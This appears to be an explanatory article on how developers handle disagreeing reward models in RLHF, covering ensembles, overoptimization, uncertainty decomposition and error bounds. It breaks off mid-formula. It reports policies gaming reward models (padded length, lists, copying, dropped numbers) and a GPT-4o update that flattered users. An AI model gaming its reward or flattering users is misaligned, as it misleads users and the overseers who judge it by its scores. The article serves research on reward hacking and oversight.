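# What to do when reward models disagree: choose one, combine them, or ask a person

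## Reward models, and why there are often several candidates

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's answers by predicting how good people would judge them to be. Developers use reward models because training a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, takes far more judgements than they can pay people to make. They collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and then use its scores to train the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model being trained is called the policy.

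A developer often has several reward models for the same task. They may all do equally well on test data and still give conflicting scores to a new answer. How the developer handles the conflict matters for human oversight, because a reward model's scores replace human judgment on every answer that no person reviews.

### Learning a score from comparisons

A reward model is usually trained on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt x, two answers, and a label recording which answer a person preferred. The developer takes an existing language model and replaces its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number, the score r(x, y) of answer y to prompt x.

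A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links these scores to human choices. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ as

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training then searches for the scores that make the recorded human choices most probable. In the notation of *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating how uncertain a reward model is, the quantity to minimize is the average over all comparisons of

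−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the answer the person chose and y⁻ the one they turned down. If the reward model puts the chosen answer two points ahead, that comparison adds 0.13 to the loss. If it puts the chosen answer two points behind, the comparison adds 2.13, so confident mistakes dominate the training signal.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Raw scores from separate reward models may therefore not be comparable.

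The labels are also noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75%. The paper's own reward models reached 60 to 75% accuracy, which is the share of held-out comparisons in which they scored the preferred answer higher.

### Selecting answers and training the policy

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

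Reinforcement learning changes the policy. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. After thousands of such steps the policy can end up a long way from where it began, so developers usually charge it for the distance. They maximize

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

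Here π is the policy in training and π₀ is the policy at the start. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over answers sampled from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π assigns more probability to answers that were unlikely under π₀. The constant λ sets the strength of the KL penalty. This penalty limits the damage a faulty reward model can do, but, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*, it does not correct the faults. It also limits changes that would improve the policy.

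Best-of-n selection also has a divergence, of at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This limit is about 1.8 for 16 answers and about 5.9 for 1,000. Researchers can therefore plot the quality of the answers against how strongly they have optimized for the reward model's score.

### Overoptimization

Experiments at OpenAI in 2022 and 2023, on models of the GPT-3 generation, showed what such a plot looks like. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to track true quality throughout optimization. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human labellers. In each pair of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as better. They generated 100,000 of these comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller reward models with between 3 million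 and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a policy against one of the smaller models and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose at first, then fell past a certain point while the smaller model's score kept rising.

That turning point is where overoptimization begins. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and
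- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly it later declines. For best-of-n, the curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the entire gain is gone. The researchers chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, and it held in a later experiment up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though the researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

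Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality X plus independent, normally distributed noise Z. Selecting for high scores then partly selects for high noise, but true quality still rises, by Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) of the rise in score. Gao and colleagues attribute the actual fall in quality mainly to answers unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, even at lengths where no person would prefer them. No labels constrain the scores of such answers, so two reward models trained on the same comparisons can extrapolate in different directions.

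In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy gets better at earning reward even on new prompts, but the reward is the wrong target. His examples of overoptimization include wordy, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful.

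The gold model that stands in for humans is itself a reward model, so its errors may correlate with those of the smaller ones, a weakness the design's inventors acknowledged. The design also can't detect a gap between what people label as better and what they actually want. It is still the standard test bed. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to study how the height of the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M, which earlier work had not established. It trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found that the peak gain grows roughly in proportion to √(log M). Over that range, M increases 500-fold, but √(log M) increases by only about 40%. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, so the slow growth of the peak gain is better established than the exact formula.

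Collecting more labels is therefore a slow way to limit overoptimization, at least when someone chooses the pairs before seeing any labels. Aouad and colleagues leave for future work both tests with human preferences and label collection that adapts as the labels come in.

### Where the candidates come from

Training a reward model again with a different random seed gives another candidate. Coste and colleagues made five this way from identical data and settings. The seed determines the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues started at an earlier stage, training five base language models from scratch with different seeds and turning each into five reward models, for 25 per task.

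In practice the candidates usually differ in more than the seed. For *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many of their own on two public collections of comparisons. The collection from the developer Skywork helped most with safety and with spotting off-topic answers, while the one from the Tulu project was better for factual accuracy. The base model also mattered. In mathematics, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat others built on Llama models ten times the size. An ordinary project that also tries a few learning rates and training lengths produces dozens of candidates.

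A developer can also download reward models. Malik and colleagues evaluated more than 100, including published ones from Skywork, Databricks and other organizations, and general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), a study of social bias, drew on a pool of 27 public reward models and policies that can serve as reward models. Reward models from different suppliers have learned from different annotators, and for that reason *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) treats some disagreement between the models as inherent.

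### Why equal accuracy does not settle the choice

The natural way to choose a reward model is by accuracy on held-out comparisons, but the leading candidates are often tied. Accuracy doesn't show which comparisons a model gets wrong. Two models that are each right 70% of the time never disagree about which answer is better if they fail on the same comparisons, but they disagree on 60% of the test set if their failures don't overlap. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a model scores two answers, although reinforcement learning responds to the size of scores as well as their order.

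The source of the test data also matters. Held-out comparisons usually resemble the training comparisons, but optimization drives the policy towards answers that resemble neither. The 25 reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues had nearly the same test accuracy but diverged once the researchers put them to use. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) similarly argues that fixed, pre-labelled test sets often fail to measure how a reward model performs on unfamiliar prompts.

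Benchmark scores are still useful. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the average score on their benchmark and performance in best-of-16 selection. The relationship was much weaker for reinforcement learning. They trained policies with 17 reward models, and among those that suited the policy, benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about equally good results. Some of the top scorers did badly because their base model came from a different lineage than the policy. Benchmark scores therefore give good reason to reject low-scoring candidates but only weak reason to trust high-scoring ones in training.

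According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals with different weights. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping this tendency in check. Before the release, offline evaluations and trials with a small number of users had generally looked good, but some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the good results and released the update, then began to withdraw it within days. The case is an imperfect example of reward models disagreeing, since the signals measured different things and several changes were made at once.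 But a few people had noticed something that the metrics had not detected, and nobody had a rule for when such a warning should override the metrics.

### A disputed answer

A developer whose candidates disagree can respond in three ways:

- Choose one reward model, on whatever evidence separates it from the others, and use it alone.
- Combine the candidates into an ensemble, whose score may be a plain average or a pessimistic score that drops where they disagree.
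- Treat the disagreement as a reason to get a human judgement, either to retrain or rank the reward models (querying) or to decide the item itself (deferral).

In this invented example, five reward models have the same test accuracy, and the developer has already put their scores on a common scale. Each model scores two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. The last column shows the result of applying the Bradley–Terry formula to each pair of scores.

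| Reward model | Score of A | Score of B | Probability that a person prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 77% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 77% |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 82% |
| 4 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 73% |
| 5 | −1.9 | 0.5 | 8% |

Four reward models favour A by a moderate margin, and the fifth favours B by a large one. Perhaps A states a made-up fact in a confident tone, and the four models learned to reward the tone. Or perhaps the fifth model's training data included few answers like A, and its low score for A is an accident. The scores in the table fit both explanations, so the developer has to decide whether to choose A, choose B, or pay someone to read the two answers.

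## What disagreement between reward models measures

In the example, four reward models scored answer A above B, and a fifth scored it far below. The developer had already put their scores on a common scale. Without that step the comparison would mean little, because two reward models can give an answer very different scores and still predict the same human preferences.

### Removing artefacts of the scale

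Because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on score differences, a reward model's scores for a prompt x can all include the same arbitrary constant, C(x). Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this constant can differ between prompts and between models, and that the comparisons don't determine it.

Suppose one reward model scores answers A and B at 2.0 and 0.8, and another scores them at 12.0 and 10.8. Both give A a 77% chance of being the preferred answer. But the second model's scores are ten points higher, so the raw scores have a high variance even though the models agree. This constant offset also causes problems for some ways of combining scores. Taking the lower score for each answer uses only the first model's scores. The median has the same problem when there are more models. A plain average is safe for choosing between answers to one prompt, because the offset raises every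 answer's average by the same amount.

Eisenstein and colleagues remove the ambiguity during training. They add a small penalty to the loss,

η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²,

where η is a small positive number. Adding C to both scores leaves their difference alone but shifts their sum by 2C, so the penalty favours the version in which the two scores lie on either side of zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same centring term and warns that developers often overlook it, which can produce "unintended large standard deviations". Reward models trained on ratings of single answers, for example for toxicity, don't need the penalty, because the ratings themselves set the level.

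A developer who has downloaded a finished reward model can centre its scores by scoring several answers to the same prompt and subtracting the average score. Standardizing each model's scores over a whole dataset is not enough, because it can leave a separate offset on each prompt (Afrin and Shihab, 2026, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*).

The other remedy is to compare preference probabilities, in which the constants cancel. This also works when each score has a margin of error. If a model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.8, each give or take 0.5, A's lead is between 0.2 and 2.2 points, and the probability that a person prefers A is between 55% and 90%. But probabilities hide differences at the extremes. Leads of five and eight points both give probabilities above 99%, although reinforcement learning would respond to them differently. Probabilities are therefore better for judging which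 answer is preferable, and centred scores for judging how much reward an answer would earn.

Prompt-level differences can also mislead a developer who checks scores against human labels. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a language model as a judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing an answer. Selecting answers by the judge's scores achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

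### Model uncertainty and label noise

After these corrections, reward models can still differ because the labels are consistent with more than one way of scoring an answer. This is model uncertainty, and more labels can reduce it. Label noise is variation in the human judgements, and more labels of the same kind do not remove it.

Disagreement between reward models can be high when disagreement between people is low, and vice versa. Suppose thousands of people compare two answers and split evenly. Reward models trained on enough of this data will all give the answers equal scores, although the next person's choice is as unpredictable as a coin toss. On an unfamiliar topic, by contrast, one reward model might put the probability that a person prefers the first answer at 95% and another at 5%, even if almost everyone would choose the same answer. Label noise adds to disagreement between reward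 models only indirectly, by making a limited set of labels less informative.

A standard formula separates the two. Let pⱼ be reward model j's probability that a person prefers A, and let p̄ be the average over the models. Then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) + variance of the pⱼ.

The left side is the total uncertainty about the next label. On the right, the first term is the models' estimate of label noise, and the second is their disagreement. In the example with five reward models, p̄ is 63% and the total is 0.232, about a third of which comes from disagreement. A similar formula uses entropy instead of variance. Its disagreement term is the mutual information, which some methods use to choose items for labelling.

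The formula assumes, as *RewardUQ* explains, that each human label is random, like the toss of a weighted coin, while the reward behind it is a fixed number. All the noise is then in the labels, and any difference between reward models is model uncertainty. This is consistent with an experiment in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), where ten reward models disagreed about the same answers. All ten were trained on the same labeled data, so differences between annotators could not explain the disagreement.

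What disagreement measures also depends on what the developer plans to deploy, according to *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026). If the developer will use one of the five models, the disagreement measures the risk of picking a bad one. Averaging their probabilities instead produces a single predictor, whose estimate is 63%. The disagreement then becomes part of that predictor's uncertainty, where it looks the same as label noise. This is a good reason to keep the individual scores, since the average alone doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from disagreement among people or among models.

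Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, divides label noise further. The variance of a new rating is the sum of

- each person's own inconsistency,
- real differences between people, and
- model uncertainty about the average rating.

Only model uncertainty shrinks as labels accumulate. If each person rates an item only once, nobody can separate inconsistency from differences between people.

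Lail tested whether model uncertainty can be measured separately from variation among people. The test used 500 simulated three-sided dice with known biases, and each die's randomness stood in for that variation. A language model read a description of each die and predicted its rolls, and a statistical model combined the prediction with up to ten actual rolls. The resulting estimate of model uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the real error and only 0.08 with the die's randomness. The language model's stated confidence was not a reliable measure of its uncertainty, averaging 91 out of 100 for dice it had no information about and 15 for dice whose descriptions made the bias almost obvious.

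A second test used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. Lail obtained extra labels for a tenth of the pairs. Choosing the pairs with the highest model uncertainty reduced error by 15.0 units, while choosing by total uncertainty reduced it by 8.2, about the same as choosing at random. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels reduced it by 14.3, and Lail's planned main comparison, which used a related score, was inconclusive. The test supports keeping label noise out of the ranking, but doesn't show that this requires an elaborate estimate.

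### When people want different things

Differences between people are common and aren't mistakes, though they count as label noise in the statistics because more labels do not remove them. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better, beyond slight preferences, in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. After analyzing samples by hand, the researchers concluded that more than 75% of these disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a prompt open to several readings. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% of the sampled disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other.

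A single reward model gives little sign of such a split. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between two answers' scores identifies the pairs people disagree on. They measured how often a model ranked a randomly chosen pair that divided people as more divisive than one on which people agreed. Guessing would score 0.5, and standard reward models scored 0.40 to 0.49. Models that predict a range of scores for each answer did better, but the best reached only about 0.62 on one dataset and 0.65 on the other, so even these models are a weak basis for deciding which items need a person's attention.

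*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or what instructions they followed. The paper proves that standard training on pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

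Borda count doesn't account for how much people care. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on university admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. Suppose that information about a grant for poorer students is worth 10 points to the 20% who need it and minus one point to the other 80%, who find it annoying. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons favor the answer without it, so the reward model learns to give answers that include it a lower score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

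Hidden context can make reward models disagree, depending on how developers divide the data. Models trained on the same mixed pool tend towards the same compromise, while models trained on different pools can disagree more as the data grows. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on labels for helpfulness, one on labels for harmlessness, and one on both. They then tested all three on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one for 52% of the prompts, the harmlessness model for 4%, and the combined model for 25%. More labels of either kind wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because the two groups of annotators were answering different questions.

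The researchers also trained models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, the answer explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data. The researchers could detect the mixture from this drop, without a record of which instructions each annotator had followed. When they used another version and ranked answers by the bottom 1% of each distribution, the harmful answer ranked higher for only 13% of the jailbreak prompts.

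If a reward model gives each answer a mean score and a spread, preference data alone can't fix their scale, because doubling all the means and spreads leaves every preference probability unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding two labels per answer, which record whether its quality passes a low and a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and scores follow a normal distribution. If 84% of people put an answer above the low threshold and 16% put it above the high one, its mean is 0.5 and its spread is about 0.5. If the shares are 98% and 2%, the mean is still 0.5 but the spread is only about 0.24. The method improved results on four datasets, but its threshold labels came from other reward models and language-model judges, so it can inherit their errors.

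An ensemble can also represent a divided population. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call an ensemble pairwise calibrated if the share of its reward models that prefer an answer matches the share of people who do. If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, reward models holding 70% of the ensemble's weight should score A higher. They proved that an ensemble can keep the average squared gap between the two shares below ε with a number of models that grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

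They built such ensembles one model at a time, training each new model on the gap left by the earlier ones. On four datasets, one of which used simulated annotators, ensembles of only two to four models came closer to the human shares than any single model that always sides with the majority. This comparison is limited because a single Bradley–Terry model can also give a probability of 70%. The ensemble's advantage is that each member can be used to train a policy with a different outlook. But the members needn't correspond to real groups of people, because infinitely many mixtures of preferences produce the same shares.

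Another possible explanation for the disputed answer in the example is that neither side is wrong, and the fifth model learned from people who want something different. But a four-to-one split in an ordinary ensemble is not evidence that a fifth of the public prefers B, because nobody trained the ensemble to match those shares. Asking several people to compare A and B would help. If they nearly all choose the same answer, at least one of the models is wrong. If they split, the developer has to decide whose preference the system should follow, because no reward model can settle that.

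### Why low disagreement can hide a large error

A reward model can be wrong without disagreeing with any other. Afrin and Shihab show how errors divide between the part that causes disagreement and the part that survives averaging. With the offsets removed, the score that reward model j gives an answer is

rⱼ = q + eⱼ,

where q is the answer's true quality and eⱼ is the model's error. Suppose there are J models. Each error averages zero over the answers to a prompt and has variance s², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ.

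Averaging the scores leaves q intact and replaces the separate errors with their mean, ē. The variance of a sum of J errors contains J variances of s² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρs². Dividing by J² gives

Var(ē) = s² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Now define disagreement D as the average squared distance between the models' scores and their mean. Every score contains the same q, so q cancels and only the errors remain:

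D = average of (eⱼ − ē)² = (average of eⱼ²) − ē².

The expected value of the first term is s², and that of the second is Var(ē). Subtracting one from the other gives

E[D] = s² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The mean's error variance and the expected disagreement therefore always add up to s². For five models with s² = 1, the total splits as follows.

| Error correlation ρ | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement | Effective number of models |
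|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

The last column is J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ), the number of models with independent errors whose average would be equally accurate. When ρ is positive, this number can't exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of models is no more accurate than averaging two independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated an effective number of 2.18 for a panel of nine language-model judges.

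Disagreement falls by nine-tenths from the top of the table to the bottom while the average score becomes less reliable, so a drop in disagreement can't be taken as a sign of growing accuracy. Disagreement is still useful when ρ is about the same for every item and only s² varies. Disagreement and the mean's error variance then rise and fall together, so disputed items are riskier. How well disagreement works as a warning signal therefore depends on how stable ρ is from item to item, and above all on whether ρ rises for the unusual answers that optimization finds.

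### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that the shared error cannot be estimated from the scores alone without further assumptions. Their proof redefines quality to include the error, which leaves the scores unchanged.

1. Choose any function h that varies between answers and averages zero over the answers to the prompt. For example, h could be positive for confident-sounding answers and negative for hesitant ones.
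2. Define a new true quality, q′ = q + h, and new errors, eⱼ′ = eⱼ − h.
3. Add them together. The h cancels, so q′ + eⱼ′ = q + eⱼ = rⱼ, and every score is the same as before.
4. Disagreement is also the same, because it depends only on the scores. But the mean error has changed from ē to ē − h.

When every reward model gives higher scores to a confident tone, people may value that tone, or they may not care about it and the models all overrate it. The scores would be identical in either case, so no calculation on the scores can show which is true, however many models there are. That takes outside evidence, such as a human label, or an assumption about which errors are possible.

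The outside evidence has errors too. Suppose the developer compares five reward models with one noisy measure of quality. The noise enters all five comparisons, so it looks exactly like an error that the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside measures and calculating each model's errors separately against each one. If the measures' errors are independent of one another and of the reward models' errors, the covariance between the two sets of results does not include the noise.

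Independent measures are hard to find. When the researchers used two learned judges from different model families as the outside measures, the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The researchers recommend combining measures that work in different ways, such as an exact check of the answer and a separate judge.

### How search exploits the remaining error

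Best-of-n selection does not pick an answer with a typical error. It picks the highest score, and an answer can score highest because it is good or because the reward models overrate it. Afrin and Shihab put a limit on the second effect. Suppose the policy generates K answers and the developer selects the one with the highest average score across the ensemble. If the mean error has tails no heavier than a normal distribution with variance v, the expected amount by which the selected answer's score exceeds its true quality is at most

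√(2v log K),

apart from any offset common to all answers to the prompt.

The selected answer's error is at most the largest of the K errors, so it is enough to bound the expected value of the largest error. For any positive λ, the exponential of λ times the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of λ times each of the K errors. The tail assumption limits the expected value of this sum to K·exp(λ²v/2). Taking the logarithm and dividing by λ shows that the expected largest error is at most (log K)/λ + λv/2. This expression is smallest at λ = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v log K).

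With five models and an error correlation of 0.5, v is 0.6 if the errors are normal. The limit is then about 1.8 points for 16 answers and 2.9 for 1,000, and it keeps growing slowly as more answers are searched. Averaging slows this growth by lowering v, but less so when the errors are more correlated. Searching 1,000 answers with a five-model ensemble gives the same limit as searching about 4 answers with one model if ρ is 0, 63 if ρ is 0.5, and 575 if ρ is 0.9. At a correlation of 0.9, the additional models therefore offer little protection against search.

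A second bound limits the loss in true quality, compared with the best of the K answers, to 2√(2v log K). Both bounds can be far above the actual values. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, which used normal errors in 120 settings, the average excess of score over quality never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its bound.

Real errors may also break the assumption about tails. If every reward model badly overrates a few rare answers, an ordinary sample may contain none of them, but a long search may well find one. The bounds are even harder to apply to policy training, because each update changes which answers the policy produces. They extend to a search that adapts to earlier scores only if the errors stay equally well behaved after each step, and Afrin and Shihab do not claim that this holds throughout training.

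They also derived a version of the bound that doesn't assume normal-like tails and needs only a known range of scores and an estimate of v from outside measures of quality. They tried it on school mathematics problems, whose answers can be checked exactly. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the typical estimate of v was 0.017, so the guarantee was too wide to be useful. They calculated that reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

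## How the candidates are built and whether their errors are shared

A developer cannot detect shared errors from the scores alone, but can choose how to build the reward models. Models that start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same comparisons have few ways to make different errors.

### Ways to build an ensemble

Each method of building an ensemble of J reward models, called members, repeats part of the training process and keeps the rest fixed. The table lists the methods roughly in order of how much of the process varies between members.

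| Method | What differs between members | What stays the same | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Which internal values the developer blanks out at random when scoring | The trained model | One training run, with part of the scoring repeated J times |
| Several heads | The small network that turns the base model's internal representation into a score | The base model and the comparisons | Little more than one reward model |
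| LoRA adapters | A small trained correction to the base model's weights | The base model and the comparisons | J light training runs and J scoring passes |
| Fine-tuning seeds | The starting values of the output layer and the order of the comparisons | The pretrained model and the comparisons | J full fine-tuning runs, and J models to store and run |
| Bootstrapped data | The sample of comparisons, usually along with the seed | The pretrained model and the source of the comparisons | The same as for fine-tuning seeds |
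| Separate pretraining | The pretrained model itself | The architecture, the source of the text and the comparisons | J pretraining runs on top of the fine-tuning |
| Different model families | The architecture, the pretraining text and often the comparisons | Whatever the suppliers have in common | No training if public models exist, but J models to run |

Bootstrapping gives each ensemble member its own training sample by drawing M comparisons at random, with replacement, from a dataset of M. Each comparison has about a 37% chance of being left out of a member's sample, so each member learns from about 63% of the distinct comparisons. Members disagree most where the scores depend on a few labels. But if people preferred the longer answer throughout the dataset, that pattern appears in every sample, and all the members can learn to reward length.

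Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix fixed and trains a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a correction of rank 16, the developer trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The members can share one copy of the base model in memory, though each still needs its own pass through the network to score an answer. Heads need less computation, because the base model processes an answer once and every head works from the resulting representation. This also limits the heads, because none of them can distinguish a real citation from an invented one if the shared representation doesn't.

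Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving reported negative results with reward model ensembles in 2022 and suspected the cause was that the ensemble members all started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues designed an experiment that could test this.

### What separate pretraining adds

Their five pretraining runs and five fine-tuning seeds gave 25 reward models per task at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. No pretraining run got through the whole text collection, so each used a different sample of it. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without adding unsupported facts. The largest reward models averaged 71.4% test accuracy on Reddit summaries and 69.2% on assistant replies, with standard deviations of only 0.8 and 0.6 percentage points.

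One reward model then picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, and the others scored its choice. At the largest size, the average score rose by 2.21 points on the choosing model's own scale, by 1.96 points when the scorers came from the same pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning seed, and by 1.68 points when they came from other pretraining runs. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore disappeared with scorers from a different pretraining run, but only about a tenth with scorers from the same run. When choosing from 16 summaries, two models picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% if they didn't.

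Reinforcement learning widened these differences. Every 2,000 steps, the researchers sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlations fell during training, most of all under a weak KL penalty, and were lower when the two models came from different pretraining runs.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether ensembles helped by averaging the scores of five models at a time. They used a larger reward model as the evaluator. The win rate is the share of prompts for which the evaluator scored the selected answer above one from the starting policy. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter models.

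| Answers selected by | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five models with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five models with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The evaluator had learned from the same comparisons as the models it judged, so it might have shared their errors. As a check, the researchers prompted a separate language model, PaLM 2, to choose between answers, and it also favoured both kinds of ensemble over single models. The advantage of separate pretraining was statistically significant for Reddit summaries but not for assistant replies.

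It is less clear that an ensemble is worth the extra computing, because the same computing budget could train a larger reward model. On Reddit summaries, five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models reached a win rate of 85.0%, about the same as one 3-billion-parameter model. Five 220-million-parameter models reached 72.1%, well below the 79.2% of a single 770-million-parameter model. On assistant replies, the ensemble and the next larger single model were within 1.3 points at both sizes. An ensemble also provides a measure of disagreement, which a single larger model can't, but it improved selection no more than the larger model did.

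Pretraining reward models separately reduced overoptimization in reinforcement learning but did not eliminate it. With the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the evaluator's average score for Reddit summaries from −0.40 to −1.78 when the reward came from a single model, and from −0.37 to −0.82 when it came from a separately pretrained ensemble. The evaluator's scores showed no such fall with the largest models, but PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization than the evaluator's scores did, with win rates dropping as the policy moved further from its starting point.

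### Errors that survived five pretraining runs

Eisenstein and colleagues looked through the trained policies' answers and identified five habits that the ensemble had failed to prevent:

- Assistant replies turned into lists. About 8% of the answers in the comparisons had this format, whether people had preferred them or not, but the share rose to roughly 50% during training.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the comparisons were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.
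- Reddit summaries also copied longer passages from the post. The longest stretch in common with the original doubled.
- News summaries became shorter.
- News summaries left out numbers.

The last two habits are an easy way to avoid factual errors, since a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer places for errors. The researchers suggest that all the reward models rewarded this strategy, which would explain why ensembles helped little on that task.

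The list format became common in policies trained with the ensemble's average score and in policies trained with three of its five members individually. So an error can persist after averaging even if it doesn't affect every member equally. Length and copying changed in the same direction in every policy, whether it was trained with the ensemble or with a single member.

Eisenstein and colleagues offer an explanation for why ensemble members fail to disagree. The members tend to disagree near the boundary between better and worse answers in the training data. Far from that data, they can all extend the same trend, such as a slight preference for length, and their agreement then looks like confidence. The researchers expect the same weakness in dropout and other methods that do not account for an answer's distance from the training data.

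### Cheaper methods and the starting model

Few developers can afford to pretrain five models, so most ensembles use one of the cheaper methods. *RewardUQ* compares four ways to attach a margin of error to a reward model's score:

- 20 heads on a frozen base model;
- eight LoRA adapters;
- 20 rounds of dropout just before the final layer of a fine-tuned model;
- a single linear head with a Bayesian estimate of how well the data determine its weights.

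The comparison counts a prediction as confident if the two answers' score ranges don't overlap. For example, if a model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.8, each give or take 0.5, its prediction that A is better counts as confident. If people preferred B, the prediction is confident and wrong. This kind of error is the most harmful for oversight because nothing in the scores would prompt anyone to check.

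A ranking score combines these counts. If a is the share of comparisons the model gets right, c⁺ the share it gets right with confidence, and c⁻ the share it gets wrong with confidence, the score is

c⁺ / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − c⁻ / ((1 − a) + 0.2a).

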